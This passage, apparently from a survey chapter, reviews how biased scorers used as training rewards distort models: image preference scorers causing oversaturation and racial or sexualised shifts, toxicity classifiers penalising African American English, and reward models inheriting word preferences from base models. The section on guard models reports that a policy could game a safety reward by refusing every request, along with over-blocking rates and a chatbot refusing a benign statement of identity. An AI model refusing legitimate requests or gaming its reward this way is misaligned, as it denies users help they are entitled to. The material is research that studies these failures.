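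Models trained on HPSv2's choices produced bright, detailed pictures with vivid colours, while those trained on PickScore's choices produced pictures with dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. Shen and colleagues based this comparison on looking at examples, but the scores on one of their test sets partly support it. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, although the same training slightly raised the HPSv2 score of FLUX.1 Fill.

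Whether such a bias does harm depends on the generator. BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant, so HPSv2 made them garish, while FLUX.1 Fill produced plain pictures that benefited from more colour. GPT-4's ratings on the same test set show the difference:

| Scorer that chose the training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
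| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average rank over all nine scorers | 82.2 | 84.6 |

HPSv2 was the best single scorer for FLUX.1 Fill but not for BrushNet, so a developer who tested it only with FLUX.1 Fill would have drawn the wrong conclusion about BrushNet. The differences between scorers for FLUX.1 Fill are small, though, and training on randomly chosen pairs changed GPT-4's ratings by up to 0.4 points.

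In the last row of the table, the combination of scorers came close to the better single scorer for both models, presumably because one scorer's preference for bright pictures and the other's for dim pictures partly cancel in the average. The combination also gave the best results overall when Shen and colleagues increased the amount of training data. With HPSv2 alone, more data kept raising the scores from HPSv2 and three other scorers, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages.

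Shen and colleagues suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many of the other scorers. If it does, high scores from several of them are not independent evidence of quality, so one scorer is an unreliable check on another.

Averaging scorers cannot remove a bias they all share or supply information that none of them has. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, training with HPSv2 and an object detector combined still produced distorted objects, because neither scorer reliably penalised them. Adding ArtifactReward, which targets the property the other scorers missed, improved the realism of T2I-R1, an existing method that already combines four rewards, from 0.49 to 0.56 for the small model.

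### Collapse near step 160

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, the group-based method used for text in the previous section. With HPSv2 as the scorer, the pictures collapsed into severe oversaturation at around step 160 while their score kept rising. UnifiedReward, another scorer, made the pictures unnaturally dark, but more gradually.

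Wang and colleagues blame the division by σ, the standard deviation of a group's scores, that GRPO uses to compute each picture's training signal (its advantage). The eight pictures in a group share a prompt and are often similar, so σ can be tiny. Dividing by σ multiplies every gap between scores by 10 when σ is 0.1, but by 500 when σ is 0.002. Gaps too small to be meaningful then affect the weights as much as real differences in quality, which Wang and colleagues call an illusory advantage.

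Small gaps between scores are less trustworthy because error can account for more of the difference. Suppose each score is the picture's true quality plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.002. If true quality within a group of pictures has a standard deviation of 0.02, errors account for about 1% of the variance in the scores. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.001, they account for 80%. GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread, so the second group affects the generator as strongly as the first, even though most of the variation in its scores is error.

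Random errors would largely cancel over thousands of groups, but a consistent bias adds up. If HPSv2 scores the more saturated picture slightly higher in most groups, those groups all push the generator towards saturation, and the rescaling makes each push full-sized. This would explain why the pictures drift towards one particular look instead of just getting noisier. HPSv2's scores also vary less within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits its earlier collapse, but two scorers are not enough to establish the pattern.

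Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Win rates spread from 0 to 1, which Wang and colleagues say prevents the illusory advantage. But GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so the final advantages have the same overall spread as before, and the larger spread of the win rates cannot by itself explain the improvement.

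Win rates also ignore the distances between scores, which may matter more. With raw scores, a picture that scores a little above seven nearly equal ones in a group of eight gets an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates and no ties, the best picture always gets 1.53, so an outlier has less influence.

In a control that helps separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, which left its ranking of pictures unchanged. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, so the conversion seems to stabilise training, but it did little to improve how well the pictures followed their prompts. On a 600-prompt benchmark graded by Gemini-2.5-Pro, the score was 61.3 before training, 63.6 with UnifiedReward's scores, 64.3 with those scores as win rates, and 69.5 with the full method. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from the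 new scorer, which compares pictures directly.

The generator trained with HPSv2 scored 58.8 on the same benchmark, below its starting level. Yet ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, which were not used in its training, all gave its images higher scores than before. Adding CLIP's score to HPSv2 raised the benchmark result to 61.8 and reduced the oversaturation but did not eliminate it.

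### Scores for matched pictures of different people

None of these experiments examined who appeared in the pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues audited six scorers for demographic bias: PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic predictor and VQAScore, which uses a model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a picture matches its text. They first used all but VQAScore to optimise new pictures. To look for the cause of the changes they saw, they then measured how all but the aesthetic predictor rate existing pictures.

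The existing pictures came from three datasets of matched sets, in which the same face or scene appears with people of different apparent race or gender. Each scorer rated them against prompts such as "A photo of a dishonest person" or "A photo of a nurse". For every prompt, Abdel Magid and colleagues fitted the regression

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

after rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1. If a scorer responded only to quality and the match with the prompt, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should be close to zero.

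Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. In the dataset of faces, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps named an occupation. The gaps followed US employment statistics, with male faces scoring higher for jobs held mostly by men and female faces for jobs held mostly by women. But male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not occur. The effect was weaker in a dataset whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because the scorer could use cues other than the face.

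On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, whether the prompt was flattering or unflattering. VQAScore also ranked pictures of White people highest for flattering prompts, but ranked them significantly lower for unflattering ones.

### What optimisation did to the people depicted

To see what happens when these scores guide generation, Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO. It keeps the weights of both the generator and the scorer fixed and changes only the random noise from which the generator starts. At each of 100 steps, the noise ε moves in the direction that raises the score:

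ε ← ε + η · ∇[ K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p) ]

Here G(ε, p) is the picture for prompt p, R is its score, η is the step size and λ sets the strength and direction of the push. K regularises the noise. The audit used three one-step image generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD.

The first set of prompts named a gender and sometimes a race and an everyday situation, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the pictures before and after optimisation in two ways. A classifier decided whether each picture contained sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and an image-segmentation model measured skin exposure, defined as

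body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair)

in pixels. PickScore had the strongest effect. It raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and the increase in skin exposure was 2.3 times as large for women. The largest rise in flagged pictures for any pairing of scorer and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α. Examples show people losing clothes or taking up sexualised poses although the prompt asked for nothing of the kind. The cause may lie partly in PickScore's training data, in which an earlier study had found child sexual abuse material, but the audit did not test this.

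The second set of prompts named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. The generators rarely produce diverse people for such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that would. They used another generator, FLUX.1-dev, to make reference pictures of people such as a Black female doctor, then adjusted the noise until "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" gave a similar person. Starting from that noise, they optimised each score and classified the person's apparent race and gender before and after. The classifier compared the picture's CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

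They also ran the optimisation in reverse, with λ = −1, to see the effect of lowering the score. The table gives the share of people whose apparent race or gender changed.

| Score | Black to White, score raised | Black to White, score lowered | Female to male, score raised | Female to male, score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 23.6% | 16.2% | 24.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 21.3% | 38.6% | 9.3% |
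| CLIP | 32.8% | 8.2% | 25.8% | 3.8% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 20.6% | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 31.2% | 8.3% | 19.4% |
| Incompression (no training data) | 10.4% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 3.9% |

People who looked White at the start almost always still looked White under HPSv2 (99.1%) and ImageReward (96.7%). PickScore turned fewer Black people White than the baseline in the last row, but it sexualised women more than any other scorer, so one fairness test is not enough.

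### Separating the scorer from the generator

Generators also have demographic biases. In the second experiment, the targets were divided evenly among four racial groups, yet the classifier labelled 1,114 of the 1,800 starting pictures as White. A developer who looked only at the final pictures could not tell whether a bias came from the generator or the scorer. Several features of the audit help to separate the two sources.

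The matched pictures already existed, so no generator under test could affect their scores. The optimisation experiments kept the generator and prompt fixed and changed only the noise, so comparing the pictures before and after removes any bias present at the start. However, the generator may return to its usual output when anything disturbs the carefully chosen noise, and the comparison does not remove that effect, which would make people look White more often whichever scorer was used.

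The incompression baseline estimates the size of that effect. It is an untrained formula that depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture, though the paper's descriptions conflict on whether it rewards or penalises that detail. Under this formula, 10.4% of Black people came to look White, compared with 86.1% under HPSv2. The comparison is imperfect because the audit followed ReNO's default settings, which weight each score differently (5.0 for HPSv2 and 0.05 for PickScore, for example), and the weighted scores may not influence the images equally strongly.

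The reversed runs, which lower the score, are better evidence because they use the same scorer and generator. Raising the HPSv2 score made people look White in 86.1% of cases, while lowering it did so in 23.6%. If disturbing the noise were enough to cause the change, the two rates should be about equal, so most of the shift depends on whether the score is raised or lowered. The same comparison shows that raising the ImageReward or CLIP score shifts women towards looking male. Raising the HPSv2 score does not seem to, because more women changed when it went down than when it went up.

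Scores on existing pictures predicted these shifts for HPSv2 and ImageReward but not for PickScore. HPSv2 and ImageReward both gave White people the highest scores, and raising either score turned most other people White. PickScore ranked the racial groups in a similar order, with smaller gaps, but raising its score turned fewer Black people White than lowering it did. Auditing PickScore only on existing pictures would have shown the direction of the bias in its scores, but not how little of that bias reached the generated pictures.

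Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of these measurements. Race and gender are not visual properties, and a synthetic person has neither, so the audit measures only how a classifier labels a picture. That classifier uses CLIP embeddings, and several scorers derive from CLIP, so optimisation may sometimes have changed the embedding more than the visible person. Matched pictures also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and background. Only 78 starting pictures showed people classified as Latino, so the figures for that group are less certain.

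The audit also optimised individual pictures and did not train a generator. ReNO follows the scorer's gradient directly, while methods such as DDPO and GRPO use only the score and change the generator for all prompts. A generator trained with HPSv2 as its reward could therefore show a larger or smaller shift than 86%.

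## Toxicity classifiers used to make language models safer

Years before the audit of image scorers, researchers had traced a similar bias from human labels, through toxicity classifiers, to the language models those classifiers steered. A toxicity classifier is a model that rates how rude or hateful a text is. The main studies date from 2019 to 2021 and probably describe the first well-documented case of a frozen scorer used for safety. The classifiers made language models less offensive, but also worse at African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and at text that mentions minorities.

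### From rated comments to a score

The most widely used classifier was Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. People rated online comments for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. A network then learned to predict the ratings from the text alone, without information about who was speaking to whom.

Perspective API gives each text a score between 0 and 1. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) treats this score as the probability that the text is toxic, so a higher score means that the text is more likely to be toxic, not that the toxicity is more severe. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) objects that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, unlike any real collection of text.

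Developers have used toxicity scores to filter training data, dropping every document above some threshold, and to guide generation. The simplest way to guide generation is best-of-n sampling, which draws several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest score. PPLM instead adjusts the language model's internal activations during generation to lower the predicted toxicity.

The score can also serve as a reward. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits a 2019 project with doing this for dialogue models, and *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) added the usual KL penalty. If P(y) is Perspective's score for an output y, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used 1 − P(y) as the reward, as did *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024). The 2023 paper also tried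 a separate reward for each sentence:

rⱼ = P(y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) − P(y₁ … yⱼ)

Rewarding each sentence j for the drop in toxicity score it causes reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, because the policy learns which sentence caused the toxicity. But the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to a constant minus P(y), the classifier's score for the full output, and any bias in P remains.

Perspective's users could not change the model, but Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained it without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a policy could have put an insult after that point without affecting the score.

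### Labels that marked a dialect as offensive

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Their estimate of the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35).

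The tweets in African American English may really have been ruder, so the correlation alone does not show that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection, for instance, came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore had new workers rate 1,351 tweets under different conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 without dialect information and 0.44 when workers saw which dialect the tweet was in. Workers also read in the instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so some may just have followed that hint. Either way, the labels depended on what the raters knew about the speaker, and a classifier given only the text lacks that information.

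Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Each false positive rate in the table is the share of tweets without a given label that the classifier wrongly assigned that label.

| Training data | Result on test tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 25,000 tweets | Wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
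| 100,000 tweets | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| 100,000 tweets | Wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, the dialect it treated worse. Its error rates imply that about 92% of the test tweets in that dialect carried the label "offensive", so a classifier that called all of them offensive would have been about 92% accurate. The first classifier mislabeled nearly half of the other 8%, but this lowered its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

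Accuracy also hides the problem because the test labels come from the same kind of raters as the training labels. If the raters marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. The dialect is also too rare in general text to affect accuracy much. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text. On a test set with the same share, a classifier that failed on all of those documents would lose 0.07 percentage points of accuracy.

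Perspective showed the same tendency. Sap and colleagues found that it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English, a score of 95%. But across 100,000 random tweets, the correlation between its score and the dialect was only 0.056, so such large gaps are not typical of everyday tweets.

### Scores that stopped tracking toxicity

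Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also filtered outputs with a different classifier, whose validation accuracy was 96.8%. They sampled up to four continuations and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01.

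For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and checked whether Perspective scored any of them above 0.5. With non-toxic prompts, this happened 44% of the time for the ordinary model, 17% with the strictest data filter, 5% with the output filter and 1% with both. They also had people rate 300 continuations per setting, and these ratings broadly matched the automatic scores.

But high scores became less and less reliable. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. After the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

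Some of this would happen even with an unbiased classifier. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, 91% of the flagged outputs are toxic. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only 8% of the flagged outputs are. From then on, lowering the score mostly means removing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, and here much of that text was about gay people.

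### What the language models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured the damage to the model by its loss, which is higher when the model gives real text a lower probability. Before filtering, the loss was nearly the same for sentences about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but afterwards it was higher for the sentences about women. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English, and among ethnic groups it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans. Strict filtering made the model worse in general, but that doesn't explain the differences between groups. The increase was not simply largest for the text that was hardest to predict, since text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering.

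A small change in loss does not rule out bias, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. If a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, no text's probability can fall below ε times its old value. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss per token then rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, that is 0.046, so a filter that blocked 99% of texts about women would look almost harmless by this measure.

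In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) made a better-controlled comparison by using non-toxic tweets with the same content in both dialects. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium (2019) and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the loss. One of the methods, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

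GeDi detoxifies a language model's output by mixing in the word probabilities of a second, smaller language model, and the strength of detoxification can be varied. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with strength for every method tested at different strengths.

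Crowdworkers also compared each method's continuations of 100 prompts with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the quality of the continuations was worse when the prompt was in African American English. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations to be more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often for those prompts as for White-aligned ones.

### From labels to policy

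Sap and colleagues measured bias in the labels and the classifiers, while Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured it mainly in the finished language models. The three studies used different training data, so none followed one set of labels through to a finished language model. The best evidence that the labels cause the bias comes from a method Xu and colleagues tested that uses no classifier and only continues training on comments labelled non-toxic. It also raised perplexity more for the minority dialect.

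None of the three studies trained a policy with the score as its reward. If the reward were 1 − P(y), the rewards for the two versions of "I saw him yesterday" would differ by 0.89. The formula for the optimal policy suggests that, at β = 5, training would lower the odds of the African American English version relative to the other by a factor of about 86 (e^(5 × 0.89) ≈ 86). Prompts that call for the dialect would start from different odds, but training would reduce them by the same factor.

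### Disputed ratings and a real reduction

One could reply that toxicity is a matter of opinion, so a "false positive" only means that one group of raters disagreed with another. Agreement among the raters Welbl and colleagues used was modest, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They also argue that a language model should not use reclaimed slurs because it belongs to no community. If so, it is not a mistake to penalize those words.

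This reply explains only a small part of the findings. Agreement was almost the same (0.48) with the detoxified models included, so noisier ratings cannot explain why high scores became less reliable. The losses and perplexities don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's output. The argument about slurs doesn't apply to the word "gay" or to the grammar of a dialect.

Detoxification did reduce toxicity as rated by humans, including in continuations of tweets in African American English, where the average rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 with the strictest data filter. That comparison used only 100 samples per setting, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The classifier was therefore a useful guide while the model still produced a lot of toxic text. Once most of that text was gone, a lower score was no longer evidence of a safer model, and only new human ratings could have shown developers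 when to stop.

### Guard models as the new rewards

Perspective API will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers on Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Where it was used for both, a model that had inherited its errors scored well because of them.

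Developers now often judge safety with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, or with a general language model. Some guard models are already used as rewards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter chatbot with one. The simplest reward depends only on whether Qwen3Guard labels the answer "Safe", and the report warns that a policy could satisfy it by refusing every request. A second version therefore adds a helpfulness score and discourages refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) computes a graded reward from a guard model's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", as ArtifactReward does for pictures.

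*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard to supply both the reward for safety and the reward for not refusing sensitive but legitimate requests. If Qwen3Guard misclassifies text on a topic, both rewards may be wrong.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested the guard models Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard in eleven languages. The harmless test sentences resembled hate speech on the surface, for example by naming a minority or quoting an insult to reject it. The hateful ones contained no slurs or swear words. The table shows four of the languages.

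| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models over-block least in Hindi but miss far more hate in Hindi than in English, so measuring only over-blocking would make them appear to treat Hindi speakers best. A larger model helped in most languages, but not in Arabic or Hindi. From the 0.6-billion-parameter to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the share of hate missed fell from 15.0% to 8.6% in English but rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in Arabic.

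These figures include only the verdict "Unsafe". Qwen3Guard also has a middle category, "Controversial", which counts as not safe in the reward described in its technical report. When Sabadin and colleagues included that category, the smallest version flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten of the languages. However, they presented each sentence as a user's request, whereas a reward is used to judge a chatbot's answer. These guard models were also not built to moderate hate speech. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety systems.

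*LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a moderation model for Singapore and reports that it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 87.1 on Singlish, the local variety of English, compared with 64.0 for OpenAI's moderation service. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined chatbots instead of guard models and found that Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

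Newer scorers can also be biased against African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on texts in the dialect and often scored them below versions in White-aligned English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text in the dialect, even when it didn't mention race. None of these audits trained a policy against a guard model and then measured how well the policy handled a minority dialect, so it is still unknown whether the losses reported in 2021 recur with the new rewards.

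## Values that reward models inherit from their base model

The toxicity classifiers learned much of their bias from human labels. A reward model may also inherit bias from the pretraining of its base model. In work from 2025 and 2026, a group based mainly at the University of Oxford found that reward models built on Google's Gemma and on Meta's Llama favour different kinds of words, and that the difference can persist after identical preference training. The group did not train a chatbot against these scores, so how much of the difference would reach one is unknown.

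### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then sorted the tokens by score to find the model's best and worst one-token answers. They called this method exhaustive token search. It is feasible because Llama 3's vocabulary has only about 128,000 tokens and Gemma's about 256,000.

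Researchers searched ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark and ranking, for the words each model scored highest. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the Llama model scored "freedom" highest. The Llama model scored "LOVE" almost as high, though, ranking it fourth at 3.25, compared with 3.36 for "freedom" and −11.4 for the lowest word on the list.

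The lowest scores were more worrying, because some went to words for minority groups. The Llama model scored "homosexuals" second lowest, above only a fragment of computer code. The Gemma model put "blacks" near the bottom, among words for killers and massacres. The team suspects that preference data mentions such groups mostly in answers that raters rejected as unsafe. Toxicity classifiers came to react to the word "gay" through the same kind of association.

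The reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones, even when the question asked for the worst thing ever. This may come from the base model, since language models give common words a high probability, which could affect the reward. Positive words are also more common, but with sentiment held constant, the effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for "worst" and in five for "greatest".

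The 2025 evidence that the base model was the cause was weak. By itself, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. But once the regression included each model's RewardBench rank, the base model's contribution was small and no longer clearly significant. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th.

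### Agency and communion

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues gave the same ten models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To measure values from the word rankings, they used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary covers agency (words about individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (words about relationships, such as "family" and "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each model and prompt, they computed the median rank of the words in each category.

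When the question asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The averages differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the two groups' ranks overlapped a lot. If both sets of ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rank from the group with the stronger preference would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

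The questions about the worst thing serve as a control. A model that scored the word "freedom" highly regardless of context would rank it highly as an answer to either question, whereas a model that valued freedom should rank it low as an answer about the worst thing. The difference between the two families did reverse for agency, communion and care, the last of which Gemma models favoured among the best things. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the families differed in the same direction on both questions, which looks more like a bias towards certain words than a difference in values.

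The most heavily rewarded words matter most for training. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma models had on average 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama models had 3.67 and 2.33. So even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, and they favor agency only relative to Gemma.

Model size could also explain some of this. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. To rule out size, the team needed evidence from the base models and from reward models it had trained under identical conditions.

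### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues first checked whether the language models already leaned the same way. They computed the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B would answer each of the 54 questions with each of 82 nouns from the Big Two list. Llama ranked agency nouns higher among the best things, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and both patterns reversed for the worst things. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions both showed this difference, so it existed before any reward model was trained.

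The second check compares two language models as if one had been trained from the other. The first section gave the formula for the best policy under a reward and a KL charge. Solving it for the reward gives, for any two models π₁ and π₂,

r(x,y) = (1/β) · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all answers to a prompt. This is the implicit reward, the one that would turn π₁ into π₂. (The paper multiplies by β instead of dividing, which does not affect the ranking of answers.) With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the highest-scoring tokens are those that Gemma would need the most encouragement to say as often as Llama does.

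The raw ratio has a practical flaw, because it gives the largest scores to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a stray symbol has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other, while "Freedom" has 0.05 and 0.5. The log ratio is 9.2 for the symbol and only 2.3 for "Freedom". Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the score is

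½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the symbol about 0.00000005.

They tested this score on a difference they created by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tried eight formulas to see which recovered the ten words. The paper states that the weighted score outperformed all the others, but its appendix reports a tie with a formula that weights by the second model's probability alone. They preferred the symmetrical version because swapping the two models reverses the ranking and changes nothing else.

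For the two small models, the score ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only the asterisks that mark bold text. Nothing in the method specified agency or communion. Some other high-ranking tokens on Llama's side are harder to interpret, such as "Un", "Cur" and "Friend". If "Friend" is the start of "Friendship", it is a communion word on the agency side.

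The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 instruction-tuned models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, so the difference is not limited to two small models. The gap also grew with model size, but this may reflect the models' confidence more than their values, because a model that concentrates its probability on one answer gets a larger weighted score for that answer even if its ranking of the answers stays the same. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was compared with the small Llama, "Love" was the only word on Gemma's side with a score noticeably different from zero, whereas the 2-billion-parameter Gemma also had "Hope" and "Life".

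### What preference training changes

In the most informative experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They trained on the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 pairs, and on sets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs drawn from Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each copy.

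Training on the Skywork preference data narrowed the gap between the two models over the first four checkpoints, but the gap then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 9,578 steps and never closed. The words whose scores changed most are consistent with this narrowing. The Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

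More training data narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, substantially so at around 100,000 pairs, while the source of the pairs made little difference. That threshold rests mainly on the largest run, which used 106,000 pairs, and the random seeds were fixed, so nobody knows how much it would vary across repeated runs. The runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence with the same data.

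The threshold did not hold for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B. Reward models built on it leaned even more towards communion than those built on Gemma. Their distance from the others did not shrink during training on Skywork, and a gap remained after more than 100,000 pairs. The amount of data a developer needs therefore depends on the base model, and a figure measured on one pair of models may not hold for another.

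At the end of these training runs on Skywork, the inherited difference shows up in the median rank of many words but not clearly in the highest-ranked tokens. The Llama reward model's top five tokens included "LOVE" and "LIFE" but not "freedom". The Gemma model's top five were variants of "Wonder" and "sonder" (a recently coined word for realising that every stranger has a rich inner life), plus "Possibility". The Qwen model's top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of "merchantability".

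### A gap after more than 630,000 comparisons

Christian and colleagues also examined two Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) from another team, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The team had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons, about six times the number that nearly closed the gap in the controlled runs. The two models still differed strikingly in how they ranked agency and communion.

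The proposed explanation concerns the last layer. A language model ends in a matrix, the language head, that turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes how a standard reward model replaces this matrix with a head that outputs a single number. Training can then discard whatever information the internal state held for predicting words. A GRM keeps the language head alongside the new one, and its training objective includes an extra term that penalises the loss of its ability to generate text. The internal state must therefore keep encoding which words are likely under the base model, so the reward head can still use that information.

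Christian and colleagues present this as a conjecture. The GRMs also differed from the controlled runs in their data and training procedure. Training reward models with and without the extra term on the same 630,000 comparisons would test the conjecture directly. If it is right, a technique meant to help reward models generalise also preserves the base model's preferences.

Three of the ten models were GRMs, including the two that preferred "love" and "freedom" in 2025. The best-known example of inheritance may therefore come from the type of reward model in which inheritance is strongest.

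### From single words to a trained policy

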